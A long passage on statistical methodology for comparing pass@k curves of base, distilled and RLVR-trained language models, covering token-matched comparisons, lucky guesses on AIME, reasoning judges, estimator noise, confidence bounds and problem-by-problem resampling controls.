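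| Tokens per problem | Student | Base, same number of samples | Base, same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 0.17 (64) | 0.06 (64) | 0.22 (250) |
| 4.1 million | 0.54 (256) | 0.23 (256) | 0.63 (1,000) |
| 16.4 million | 0.95 (1,024) | 0.64 (1,024) | 0.98 (4,000) |

The student is three times as likely to succeed on each attempt and leads when both models get the same number of samples. It falls behind when both get the same number of tokens, because each of its attempts uses almost four times as many. When success rates are small, the student leads at equal token counts only if its success rate has grown by a larger factor than its response length.

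Responses rarely use the full token limit, so the experimenter should count the tokens each model actually generated. An equal-token curve plots pass@k against the average number of tokens generated per problem instead of against k. It needs no new runs if the base model already has enough samples. Token counts only approximate computation, since a token late in a long response takes more computation than an early one.

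The set of problems a model can solve depends on its success rate per attempt, so testing whether distillation expands that set requires the equal-sample curve. The equal-token curve shows whether it is better, on a fixed token budget, to run the student or to sample the base model more often. If the student leads on both curves, it has gained more than the ability to use extra tokens on each attempt.

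### What else to try on the base model

Before calling a problem out of the base model's reach, the experimenter should try other ways to elicit a solution, starting with few-shot prompts. Yue and colleagues had a good reason to avoid these prompts in the main comparison, but as an extra test they can show whether the base model fails only because it doesn't know what kind of response to write. Example solutions from the base model itself add no outside knowledge, whereas a teacher's traces bring in some of the information that distillation supplies. If a few teacher traces in the prompt were enough for the base model to solve the student's newly solved problems, the student's training probably brought out an ability that the base model already had.

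Even a very small hint can help. Zhang and colleagues raised the pass@16 of Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME from 30% to 35% by making every response begin with the word "Alright".

A different approach keeps the prompt and changes the sampler. Karan and Du developed power sampling, which favours whole responses that have high probability under the base model. If a response has probability P under that model, power sampling aims to draw it with probability proportional to P^α. Karan and Du used α = 4.

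Unlike power sampling, low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each token to a power separately. Suppose a response can begin with token A, which leads to one continuation with a total probability of 0.40, or token B, which leads to three continuations with total probabilities of 0.20 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, which makes A more likely. Low-temperature sampling gives A the same weight but gives B a weight of 0.60² = 0.36, which makes B more likely. Power sampling can therefore avoid a likely first token that leads only to improbable solutions.

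No one can compute P^α for every possible response, so Karan and Du approximated it. Their algorithm writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on its probability under the base model. It repeats this ten times per block and uses about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method with comparable accuracy that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

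On MATH500, power sampling raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to an RLVR model's 78.5%. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so most of the gain was possible without the new algorithm. At large k, the pass@k curve for power sampling met the base model's curve under ordinary sampling, so the method made solutions the base model could already find more frequent without visibly increasing the number of problems solved.

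Zhang and colleagues found the same when they retested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base. With eight samples per problem, it raised pass@1 on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5% but solved 400 of the 500 problems, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. It solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and it lost ten. On AIME it gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Power sampling is therefore useful for showing how much of a pass@1 gain could come from sharpening, but it is unlikely to find solutions that ordinary sampling misses. Other prompts and temperatures look more promising for finding those.

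Sampling the base model 1,024 times with each of five prompts gives it 5,120 attempts at a problem, and the student should get the same opportunities. If the base solves a problem only with a special prompt, it is fairest to report that it failed under the standard settings and succeeded under the stronger ones.

### Correct answers by guessing

With enough attempts, a model can give the right answer without solving the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (2026) notes in its description of the test. A program that picked one of these 1,000 numbers at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts with probability

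1 − 0.999^256 ≈ 0.23,

and in 1,024 attempts with probability 0.64. On a 30-problem AIME, it would "solve" about seven problems at k = 256 and 19 at k = 1,024.

Language models don't guess uniformly. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer gains nothing from more attempts, while one whose faulty attempts end in many different plausible numbers may do better than the random program. If the base model reaches correct answers without sound reasoning more often than the student does, guessing can raise its curve more, which would hide the student's real expansion at large k.

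Models do sometimes guess correctly. When Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe increased the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at one temperature, Qwen3-4B at first appeared to solve more AIME problems. They had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with human solutions, and it rejected all the new successes.

Yue and colleagues tried to remove problems that are easy to guess. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer each problem many times without reasoning, and discarded those it answered correctly at least once but on fewer than 5% of attempts. They kept the problems it never answered correctly, and also those it answered correctly more often, which they considered easy enough to solve properly. The filter cut AIME 2024 from 30 problems to 18, and the base and RLVR curves kept much the same shape. Yue and colleagues call the filter heuristic. Its result depends on the number of direct attempts, since enough attempts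 would produce a lucky correct answer to almost any AIME problem. It also depends on one model's guesses, and a student may guess differently.

### Checking the reasoning by hand

Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and in a set of visual problems that combine mathematics with images. The hardest problems were those that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The team counted a problem as properly solved if at least one response had valid reasoning.

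| Problems | Model | Answered correctly | With valid reasoning at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | RLVR | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024, after the filter | Base | 7 | 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case |
| AIME 2024, after the filter | RLVR | 6 | 4 |
| Visual problems | Base and RLVR, each | 8 | 7 |

These checks suggest that most of the base model's rare correct answers came from valid reasoning, though the AIME figures come from very few problems. None of the checks covered the distilled student, so the evidence that its curve stays above the base model's lacks a similar check of the student's reasoning.

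Careful readers can disagree about whether a solution is valid. Yue and colleagues printed an AIME response from Qwen2.5-7B as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the correct answer is 73. The model's final equation is sound, but it adds up the owners of each item to 1,924 when the sum is 2,024. It then writes 805 for a quantity that is really 905. The two errors cancel, so the response still reaches 73. A reader who looks for the right method might accept this solution, while one who checks every line would reject it. An experimenter should choose the standard in advance and judge both models' responses without knowing which model wrote them.

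### CoT-Pass@K

Reading every response by hand is impractical at large k. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT, another name for a reasoning trace) are correct. The formula is otherwise the same as for pass@k, so the CoT-Pass@K curve can never lie above the pass@k curve.

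A language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judges the reasoning. Wen and colleagues prompt it to look for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and for missing steps, before it gives a verdict of yes or no. It judges each response three times. They report results under three rules, which accept a response if it passes at least one, at least two or all three checks.

The judge rejected one answer to an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, yet reached the correct answer of 480.

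On AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it, in ordinary pass@k, but the RLVR model kept a clear lead up to 1,024 samples under the stricter CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues conclude that RLVR had expanded what the model could solve. The difference was smaller on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model could solve most problems with correct reasoning given enough attempts. RLVR brought no improvement on the Minerva benchmark.

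How much to trust this reversal depends on how accurate the judge is. Wen and colleagues admit that it makes mistakes and checked many verdicts by hand. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly accepts a faulty response 20% of the time would accept it three times in a row in only 0.8% of cases. But the same model may well overlook the same error every time, and then repeating the check would not help.

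The judge's mistakes also matter more at large k. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer to a problem 100 times, always with faulty reasoning. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of these responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass and the problem will count as solved. Wrongly rejecting valid solutions hurts a model that rarely succeeds. If the base model has only one valid solution among 1,024 samples and the judge rejects it, the problem counts as unsolved, while a student with 50 valid solutions can lose a few and still get credit. The instruction to mark missing steps as errors may add to this bias, because base models tend to write shorter solutions. The judge may also favour reasoning in the style of DeepSeek-R1, since DeepSeek distilled the judge from a later version of that model.

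Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K to compare DeepSeek's 7B student with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, an RLVR model trained from that student, and found no distinct difference at large k. They did not compare the student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their results don't show whether distillation expands the set of problems a model solves with valid reasoning.

### Why programming problems are harder to guess

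Programming tests avoid much of this difficulty because a program has to produce the right output for many inputs. If a problem had ten independent tests, each with a yes-or-no answer, random guessing would pass them all only once in 1,024 attempts on average, and most real tests require more than a yes or no. For this reason, both Yue et al. and Wen et al. consider pass@k more reliable for code than for mathematics.

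A faulty program can still pass if no test covers the case in which it fails, and such programs are more likely to appear among thousands of samples. The experimenter can run every accepted program on a second, larger set of tests, which takes far less work than judging written reasoning. In their programming experiments, Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues sampled DeepSeek's students only as starting points for RLVR. Sampling Qwen2.5-14B and its student on the same programming problems, with the same response limit, would test distillation with little risk of guessing.

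## Estimating the curves and bounding what was never observed

An experimenter can't observe a problem's success rate p directly, only the number c of correct responses among n samples. Measuring each point of a pass@k curve separately would require a new group of k samples for every k. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the whole curve from one batch.

### Estimating pass@k from one batch

Suppose the experimenter picks k of the n responses at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong responses. The share of groups with at least one correct response is the estimate of pass@k:

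estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Any given group of k responses consists of k independent attempts, so the probability that it contains a correct one is pass@k. The estimate is the fraction of all such groups that contain a correct response, so its expected value is also pass@k, which means it is unbiased.

With n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, the responses form 252 possible groups of five, of which 126 miss the correct response, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed rate c/n = 0.1 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. The formula flattens out as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The error is large for problems with rare successes. The base model's score usually depends on such problems more than the student's does, so the shortcut would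 tend to favour the student at large k.

C(n, k) becomes enormous for realistic batches, so Chen and colleagues multiply the terms (1 − k/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n and subtract the product from 1. With a single correct response, the product has only one term and the estimate is k/n.

### The noisy right end of the curve

At k = n, the only possible group is the whole batch. The estimate is 1 if any response was correct and 0 if none was, so one correct response gives the same estimate as a thousand. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) derive the estimate's variance for a single problem as p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. For a problem with p = 0.003 and 256 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.003 at k = 1 and about 0.5, the maximum for a yes-or-no result, at k = 256.

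Drawing more samples than the largest k on the curve reduces this noise. The table gives the worst case, in which every problem has a success rate of about 0.5/k to 0.7/k, where its estimate is noisiest.

| Samples drawn | Credit for one correct response | Standard deviation, one problem | 95% margin, 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = k | 1 | 0.50 | ±18 points |
| n = 2k | 0.5 | 0.32 | ±12 points |
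| n = 4k | 0.25 | 0.22 | ±8 points |
| n = 8k | 0.125 | 0.15 | ±6 points |

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) makes a similar worst-case calculation and recommends an n of at least 2k to 4k. Its margins are only 1.4 to 2.0 points for MBPP, a set of 974 programming problems. Estimates for a 30-problem competition need more care, although real margins are smaller than the worst case because many problems have success rates close to 0 or well above 1/k.

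Papers differ in how many samples (n) they draw relative to the largest k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for values of k up to 100, and *QuestA* (2025) also sets n to at least 2k. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k, for example 128 on MATH500 and 1,024 on AIME 2024, and Kim and colleagues did the same with 256. Their curves are therefore noisiest at the right-hand end, and the argument about new problems depends on those points.

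Estimated pass@k at large k can depend on a few correct responses. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates for Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 1,024 samples per problem. On AIME 2025, pass@k rose from 55.1% at k = 512 to 66.7% at k = 1,024, an increase of about 3.5 problems. A problem with one correct response contributes 0.5 at k = 512 and 1 at k = 1,024, and a problem with more correct responses contributes less to the rise. The increase therefore came from about seven problems that the model solved once each, or from a larger number that it solved a few times.

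A sensible rule is to draw at least four times as many samples as the largest k reported. With four times as many, one lucky answer on a 30-problem test raises pass@k at that k by 0.8 percentage points, instead of the 3.3 it would add with only k samples. The extra samples make the contribution of guessing less erratic but don't lower its average, because they also give the model more chances to guess.

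A lead that persists over several values of k is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, for a problem with some correct and some incorrect responses, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k. Leads at 256, 512 and 1,024 from the same batch are therefore not independent evidence.

### What zero successes prove

Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n failures in a row, to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

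upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the true success rate were at or above the bound, a run of n failures would happen at most 5% of the time.

| Samples without a success | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of missing a problem with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

Kim and colleagues use this bound to justify treating a problem as outside the base model's distribution after 256 failures. The bound is then 1.2%, just above the thresholds they call typical. For AIME 2025 they doubled the base model's samples to 512, which lowers the bound to 0.6%. At 8,192 samples, the most Wu and colleagues used, it is 0.037%.

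Small batches are much less informative. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) warns against treating eight failures during RLVR training as proof that a problem is unsolved.

The 95% confidence level applies to one problem at a time. If a model had a success rate of 0.29% on each of 100 problems, it would fail all 1,024 attempts on about five of them, and the experimenter would wrongly place those five below the bound. A bound that holds for all N problems on a test at once uses 0.05/N in place of 0.05 in the formula. With 30 problems and 1,024 attempts at each, the bound rises from 0.29% to 0.62%.

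The student's successes need the same caution. Suppose the student succeeds once and the base model never does in the same number of samples. If the two models had equal success rates, a single success would come from the student half the time. If there were five successes instead of one, the probability that all five came from the student would be 1 in 32.

### Choosing the number of samples

The threshold ε that defines the solvable set determines how many samples the experimenter needs. If all n samples on a problem fail, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on it is below ε only if n is at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε), or about 3/ε. The experimenter should fix ε first, work out n, and draw the curve only up to k = n/4.

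The number of tokens generated is the number of problems times n times the average response length. The table uses 30 problems, 1,000 tokens per base response and 6,000 per student response. Yue and colleagues print two AIME responses from Qwen2.5-7B that are close to the base length, and the mathematical samples in DeepSeek's training data have an average length close to the student length.

| Threshold ε | Samples per problem | Largest k to plot | Base model's tokens | Student's tokens |
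|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 74 | 9 million | 54 million |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 748 | 90 million | 539 million |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 7,489 | 899 million | 5.4 billion |

Lowering the threshold tenfold requires ten times as many tokens. On a 500-problem set such as MATH500, every token count would be about 17 times as high if responses were the same length.

Sampling in two stages saves much of this. The experimenter draws 299 samples for every problem, then continues to 2,995 only for problems the model has not solved, using the same rule for both models. The upper bound still holds for a problem the model fails to solve in all 2,995 attempts. The count of problems solved within 2,995 attempts is also valid, since a problem solved early would count either way. But the curve at smaller k must come from the first stage alone, because the estimator assumes that n was fixed in advance, and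 drawing extra samples only for unsolved problems would push the curve up.

### Whether the result carries over to other problems

More samples show more precisely what the two models do on the problems tested. They don't show whether the student would also lead on other problems of the same kind, because 20 problems with 10,000 attempts each are still only 20 problems. Take an invented test with these results at the largest k:

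| | Base model solved | Base model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Student solved | 10 | 6 |
| Student failed | 1 | 3 |

The base model's coverage is 55% and the student's is 80%, a lead of 25 points.

A bootstrap estimates how much this lead would vary with a different selection of problems. The experimenter draws 20 problems from the list at random with replacement, keeping both models' results for each problem, and computes the student's lead on the new list. After repeating this thousands of times, the experimenter takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads. Here it runs from 0 to 50 points.

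This simple version, the percentile bootstrap, can be biased in small samples, according to *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which also describes a version that corrects for bias and skew. Separate error bars for each model, such as the standard errors over problems in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), are less suitable for a comparison because they don't account for the same problems tending to be hard for both models.

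With so few problems, the exact form of McNemar's paired test is safer. It uses only the seven problems on which the models differed and sets aside the 13 on which they had the same result. If the models were equally good, each of the seven would be as likely to favour the base as the student. The probability that at least six would favour the student is then 8/128, or 6.25%. Counting equally lopsided results in the base's favour doubles this to 12.5%, so the 25-point lead could easily be chance.

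To reach significance at the usual 5% level, the two-sided test needs at least six problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, even if all six favor the same model. On AIME 2025, Kim and colleagues measured 70.0% for DeepSeek's 1.5B student and 56.7% for its base, a gap of only four problems.

Yue and colleagues list which AIME 2024 problems each model solved in one of their RLVR comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30, and the RLVR model trained from it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The two models therefore differ on four problems, all in the base model's favour, and a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.125. The evidence that RLVR reduces coverage is that the same pattern appears on many benchmarks and model families, since this one test would not establish it.

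Resampling a model's responses instead of the problems measures only the sampling noise on the problems tested. It fails on the problems that matter most, those with no correct responses, because every resample will also have none and the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty will be zero. The zero-success bound is the right method for those problems. Neither method makes a test more representative, so an interval calculated from AIME problems applies to similar competition problems, not to mathematics in general.

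### Predicting the curve beyond the samples drawn

Drawing thousands of samples per problem takes a lot of compute, so several researchers have tried to predict pass@k at values of k larger than n, the number of samples drawn per problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows why the data alone can't determine these values. If p is the probability that a single response to a problem is correct, the counts of correct responses determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ over the problems, while pass@k also depends on higher powers when k is larger than n.

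With one sample per problem, a score of 10% could come from a success rate of 0.1 on every problem, which would make pass@2 equal to 19%, or from always solving one problem in ten and never the rest, which would leave pass@2 at 10%. Testing more problems once each would not distinguish the two cases.

Predictions therefore rely on an assumption about how success rates are distributed, and above all about how many lie near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts a theorem by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) that makes this precise. If the density of success rates near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1) for positive constants C and b, the share of problems still unsolved at large k is approximately

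C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function. With b = 0.5, for example, quadrupling k halves the unsolved share. The curve then climbs all the way to 100%, because the assumed distribution has no group of problems with p exactly zero.

A common shortcut is to fit a straight line to log pass@k against log k. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicted pass rates above 100%. The fitted points are not independent and vary in precision, and the curve may not follow a power law at the values of k used for the fit.

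Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes depending on its two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best fit the observed counts and calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. They also give hard problems more attempts by always sampling next from the problem with the fewest successes, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. They tested this on existing datasets with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, covering mathematics, programming and attempts to elicit harmful responses. Using a small part of this data, their method predicted the full results more accurately than earlier methods did.

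The method works well for planning a sampling budget, but it assumes part of the answer to whether distillation lets a model solve new problems. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every success rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every problem becomes solvable at a large enough k. Suppose the fit gives α = 0.2 and β = 1, and a problem has failed 1,024 times. The fitted distribution then assigns it an average success rate of 0.0002 and a 38% chance of being solved in 10,000 further attempts. It would give the same numbers for a problem that the language model can never solve. One check is to refit with an extra parameter for the share of problems whose success rate is exactly 0. If the two versions fit about equally well but only one predicts that the curves cross, the experimenter needs more samples.

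*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) does not assume a particular distribution, so its intervals are much wider. The upper limit for pass@1024 stays near 100% whenever some problems remain unsolved. For example, if a model has failed a problem in all 64 attempts, its success rate on that problem could still be as high as 4.6%, which would make a success within 1,024 attempts almost certain. Predictions from a fitted distribution have much narrower intervals only because they assume that distribution.

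*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with an estimate of the average success rate and a credible interval, the range that contains the true value with a stated probability. The method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any sampling, and updates it with the observed counts. In tests with 11 models and up to 80 attempts per problem, this estimate reached a stable ranking sooner than pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8.

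However, the reference ranking used average accuracy over 80 attempts, and Hariri and colleagues prove that their own method always gives the same ranking as average accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that pass@k is a slow way to learn which model has the higher pass@1, not that it measures coverage poorly. A ranking by coverage can legitimately differ from one by average accuracy. The credible intervals also apply only to the problems tested.

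The uniform prior is also unsuitable for problems with no successes. After n failures, it implies an average pass@n of about 0.5, however large n is. On a 30-problem test with 13 unsolved problems, a coverage estimate based on this prior would count about 6.5 of the unsolved problems as solved.

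## Reading the result problem by problem

A pass@k curve is an average over problems, so different changes can produce the same curve. If a base model and its student each solve 60 of 100 problems at the largest k, they may have solved the same 60, or the student may have lost 15 of them and gained 15 others. To tell these cases apart, you need a list of the problems each model solved.

Yue and colleagues list the problems each model solved, out of about 50 from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M solved 23 of them, and Coder-R1, an RLVR model trained from it, solved 20. The average shows only the net loss of three problems, but the lists show that Coder-R1 failed four problems the original model solved and solved one it did not.

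### Why the curves for one problem never cross

Ge and colleagues prove that, for a single problem, pass@k rises and falls with the success rate p at every k, because 1 − (1 − p)^k increases with p. A student that solves the problem more often than its base in one attempt is therefore also more likely to solve it at least once in 1,000. The same is true of the estimated curves if both models have the same number of samples, because an extra correct response never lowers the estimate.

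If the model's average pass@k curves before and after distillation cross, and the crossing isn't sampling noise, training must have raised the success rate on some problems and lowered it on others. The model can also get worse at some problems without the curves crossing, because its average pass@k may still be higher than before at every k.

How much each problem matters depends on k. If a problem's success rate changes by a small amount Δp, its pass@k changes by about

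k(1 − p)^(k−1) × Δp.

The factor in front of Δp is the weight that pass@k gives to the change.

| Success rate before training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0005 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.0005 | about 0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.8 | 71 | 6.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 15.8 | 198 | 368 |

At k = 1, a small change in success rate affects the average pass@k equally for every problem. At large k, it has almost no effect for a problem that the model often solves, because the model would succeed within k attempts either way. For a problem with success rate p, the effect is greatest when k is near 1/p, so a change to a problem with a success rate of 0.005 shows most clearly at around 200 samples. For larger changes, the exact difference in the problem's pass@k is (1 − p_before)^k − (1 − p_after)^k.

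### A reversal with two problems

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one, and distillation raises the success rate on the easy problem from 0.5 to 0.7 but lowers it on the hard problem from 0.005 to 0.001.

| Average pass@k | k = 1 | k = 6 | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 0.507 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.997 | 1.00 |
| Student | 0.35 | 0.503 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

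The student leads by ten points on one attempt and trails by almost 18 points at 1,024. With 1,024 attempts, both models are practically certain to solve the easy problem, so the whole difference comes from the hard one. The student can still solve the hard problem, and would do so 98% of the time within 4,096 attempts. But it would fail in 36% of runs of 1,024 samples, and an experimenter who saw such a run might conclude that distillation had removed an ability.

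Ge and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a reversal of this kind. Let G be the total rise in success rates on the problems that improved, divided by the number of problems on the test, and let L be the total fall on the problems that got worse, divided by the same number. Suppose that every improved problem started with a success rate of at least p₊, that every worsened problem started at or below p₋, and that p₋ is smaller than p₊. Then pass@1 rises and pass@k falls if

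1 < G/L < ((1 − p₋)/(1 − p₊))^(k−1).

The left-hand inequality means that the gains exceed the losses at k = 1. The right-hand side compares the weights. An improved problem starts at p₊ or above and moves up, so its weight is at most k(1 − p₊)^(k−1). A worsened problem starts at p₋ or below and moves down, so its weight is at least k(1 − p₋)^(k−1). When the second limit divided by the first exceeds G/L, the losses must outweigh the gains.

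In the two-problem example, G is 0.1, L is 0.002 and their ratio is 50. The right-hand side is 1.99^(k−1), which first exceeds 50 at k = 7. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the student is already behind at k = 6. A reversal does not require extremely rare successes. Ge and colleagues give an example with p₊ = 0.2, p₋ = 0.02 and gains three times as large as the losses, where pass@10 is already lower than before training.

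The curves can also cross more than once. Suppose training changes the success rates on three problems from 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005 to 0.7, 0.01 and 0.002. The trained model's average pass@k is higher than the original model's at k = 1 (0.24 vs. 0.18), lower at k = 32 (0.45 vs. 0.61), and higher again at k = 1,024 (0.96 vs. 0.80). Someone who stopped at 32 samples would therefore report that coverage shrank, when continuing to 1,024 would have shown a gain.

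Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a limit on how many times two models' pass@k curves can cross. The proof compares the share of problems that each model solves at a rate above a threshold, for every threshold between 0 and 1. The curves can cross at most as many times as the model with the larger share changes as the threshold rises, which is twice in the three-problem example. Liu also argues that RLVR can never raise pass@1 without making some problem harder, but that conclusion, unlike the limit on crossings, assumes that each of the model's solution strategies is the only way to solve certain problems.

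### Listing and grouping the problems

The experimenter first sorts the problems into four lists: those solved by both models, by neither, by only the base model (lost), and by only the student (gained). If both models have the same number of samples, the student's coverage minus the base model's is the number gained minus the number lost, divided by the total number of problems. Reporting the gained and lost counts separately shows whether a small difference comes from a few changes or from many that cancel.

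The next step is to group the problems by how often the base model solved them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) uses four groups. The easiest problems have a success rate above 0.6, and the next group runs from 0.1 to 0.6. The paper splits problems below 0.1 at a success rate of about 0.002, above which the base model has more than a 40% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts. With 256 base-model samples per problem, the four groups correspond roughly to 154 or more successes, 26 to 153, 1 to 25, and none.

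A movement table then shows how many problems moved from each group before training to each group after it, including those that stayed put. Kim and colleagues made one for RLVR. The table is more informative than a histogram of success rates for each model. For example, Yue and colleagues' histograms show more problems with success rates near 0 and near 1 after RLVR, but not what those problems' success rates were before.

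Problems that a model solves equally often before training can move in opposite directions afterward. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compares ProRL with its starting model, DeepSeek's 1.5B student, on two AIME 2024 problems. The starting model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the pattern held when Yang split the attempts into two halves. ProRL solved the first problem in 53 of 64 attempts in one half and 52 of 64 in the other, and it never solved the second problem in either half. An average over problems with the same starting rate would have hidden the second problem's drop to zero.

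### Sampling the base model again

Some problems change groups even without training, because the number of successes in each batch of samples depends partly on luck. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 256 samples and that is its true success rate, it has a 13% chance of failing on all of the next 256 samples. On the same assumption, the chance is 37% after one success, 5% after three and below 1% after five.

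Luck also creates false gains, as it does when a benchmark keeps only the problems that one model failed. If a base model has a 0.002 chance of solving each of 100 problems per attempt, it will solve about 40 of them and miss about 60 in 256 attempts at each. In a second batch of the same size, the same model will solve about 24 of the 60 it missed and miss about 24 of the 40 it solved. Coverage is about 40% both times, so these errors cancel in the average curve, but they add false entries to the lists of gained and lost problems.

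The control is therefore to draw a fresh batch of samples from the base model, with the same settings and sample count, and make a second movement table from it. The invented table below covers 300 problems: the 100 just described, 60 that the base model never solves, and 140 that it solves easily.

| Successes in the base's first 256 samples | Model sampled next | 0 successes | 1 to 25 | 26 or more |
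|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (120 problems) | Student | 80 | 25 | 15 |
| 0 (120 problems) | Base again | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 to 25 (40 problems) | Student | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 to 25 (40 problems) | Base again | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 or more (140 problems) | Student | 0 | 2 | 138 |
| 26 or more (140 problems) | Base again | 0 | 0 | 140 |

The student solved 40 problems that the base had not, and missed 18 that the base had solved. When the base was sampled again, it also solved 24 new problems, all with few successes, which is about as many as the 25 that the student solved only occasionally. The other 15 gains are good evidence of expansion, because they went from no successes to 26 or more and no problem did so in the control. The 18 losses are not evidence of harm, because the base missed more of the same 40 problems on its second try. The experimenter should use any further samples to test whether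 the base ever solves the 15 problems.

The control matters more when each problem is sampled only a few times. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (*Adaptive Guidance*, 2025) counts a capability gain when the untrained model fails a problem 16 times and the trained model then solves it in one attempt, so some of these gains may be on problems that the untrained model could already solve. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined problems that RLVR had supposedly failed to teach. It found that labels based on few samples were unreliable for individual problems, and that small samples explained much of the apparent disagreement between training runs.

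Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, used separate sets of base-model samples to test whether different RLVR runs improve the same problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Duan used 128 samples to select problems the base model rarely solved and two further sets of 64 to measure the gains. If every run were compared with the same set, an unluckily low count of correct base answers on a problem would make all the runs appear to improve on it, which would inflate their agreement. With separate sets, the estimated upper limit on how well the average gains could be predicted fell from 0.90 to 0.84, so most of the agreement was real.

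Duan also found that most of the variation in one run's gains was specific to that run, and sampling noise accounted for only 5% to 7% of it. Drawing fresh samples from the same model can't remove the differences between training runs. If distillation behaves similarly, testing a claim that it makes a particular problem solvable requires training a second student with a different random seed.

### Checking why a problem was lost

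For a lost problem, the experimenter also needs fresh samples from the student. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, did this for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. They compared an early and a late checkpoint of one RLVR run on 150 puzzles, with 320 samples per puzzle. Both checkpoints solved 58 puzzles, and only the early one solved another 33. They then sampled the late checkpoint up to 2,048 times on each of the 33 lost puzzles and on each of 33 puzzles it had kept. It solved every kept puzzle within 64 samples and none of the lost ones.

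Bad luck can't explain those losses, but they don't prove that the model had lost the necessary arithmetic. None of the late checkpoint's original responses to the lost puzzles contained an answer that the checker could read. When Zhou and Li had the model continue from one of its own failed attempts without a hint, about 12% of the continuations reached a valid solution. Supplying a workable first number and operation raised this to 23%.

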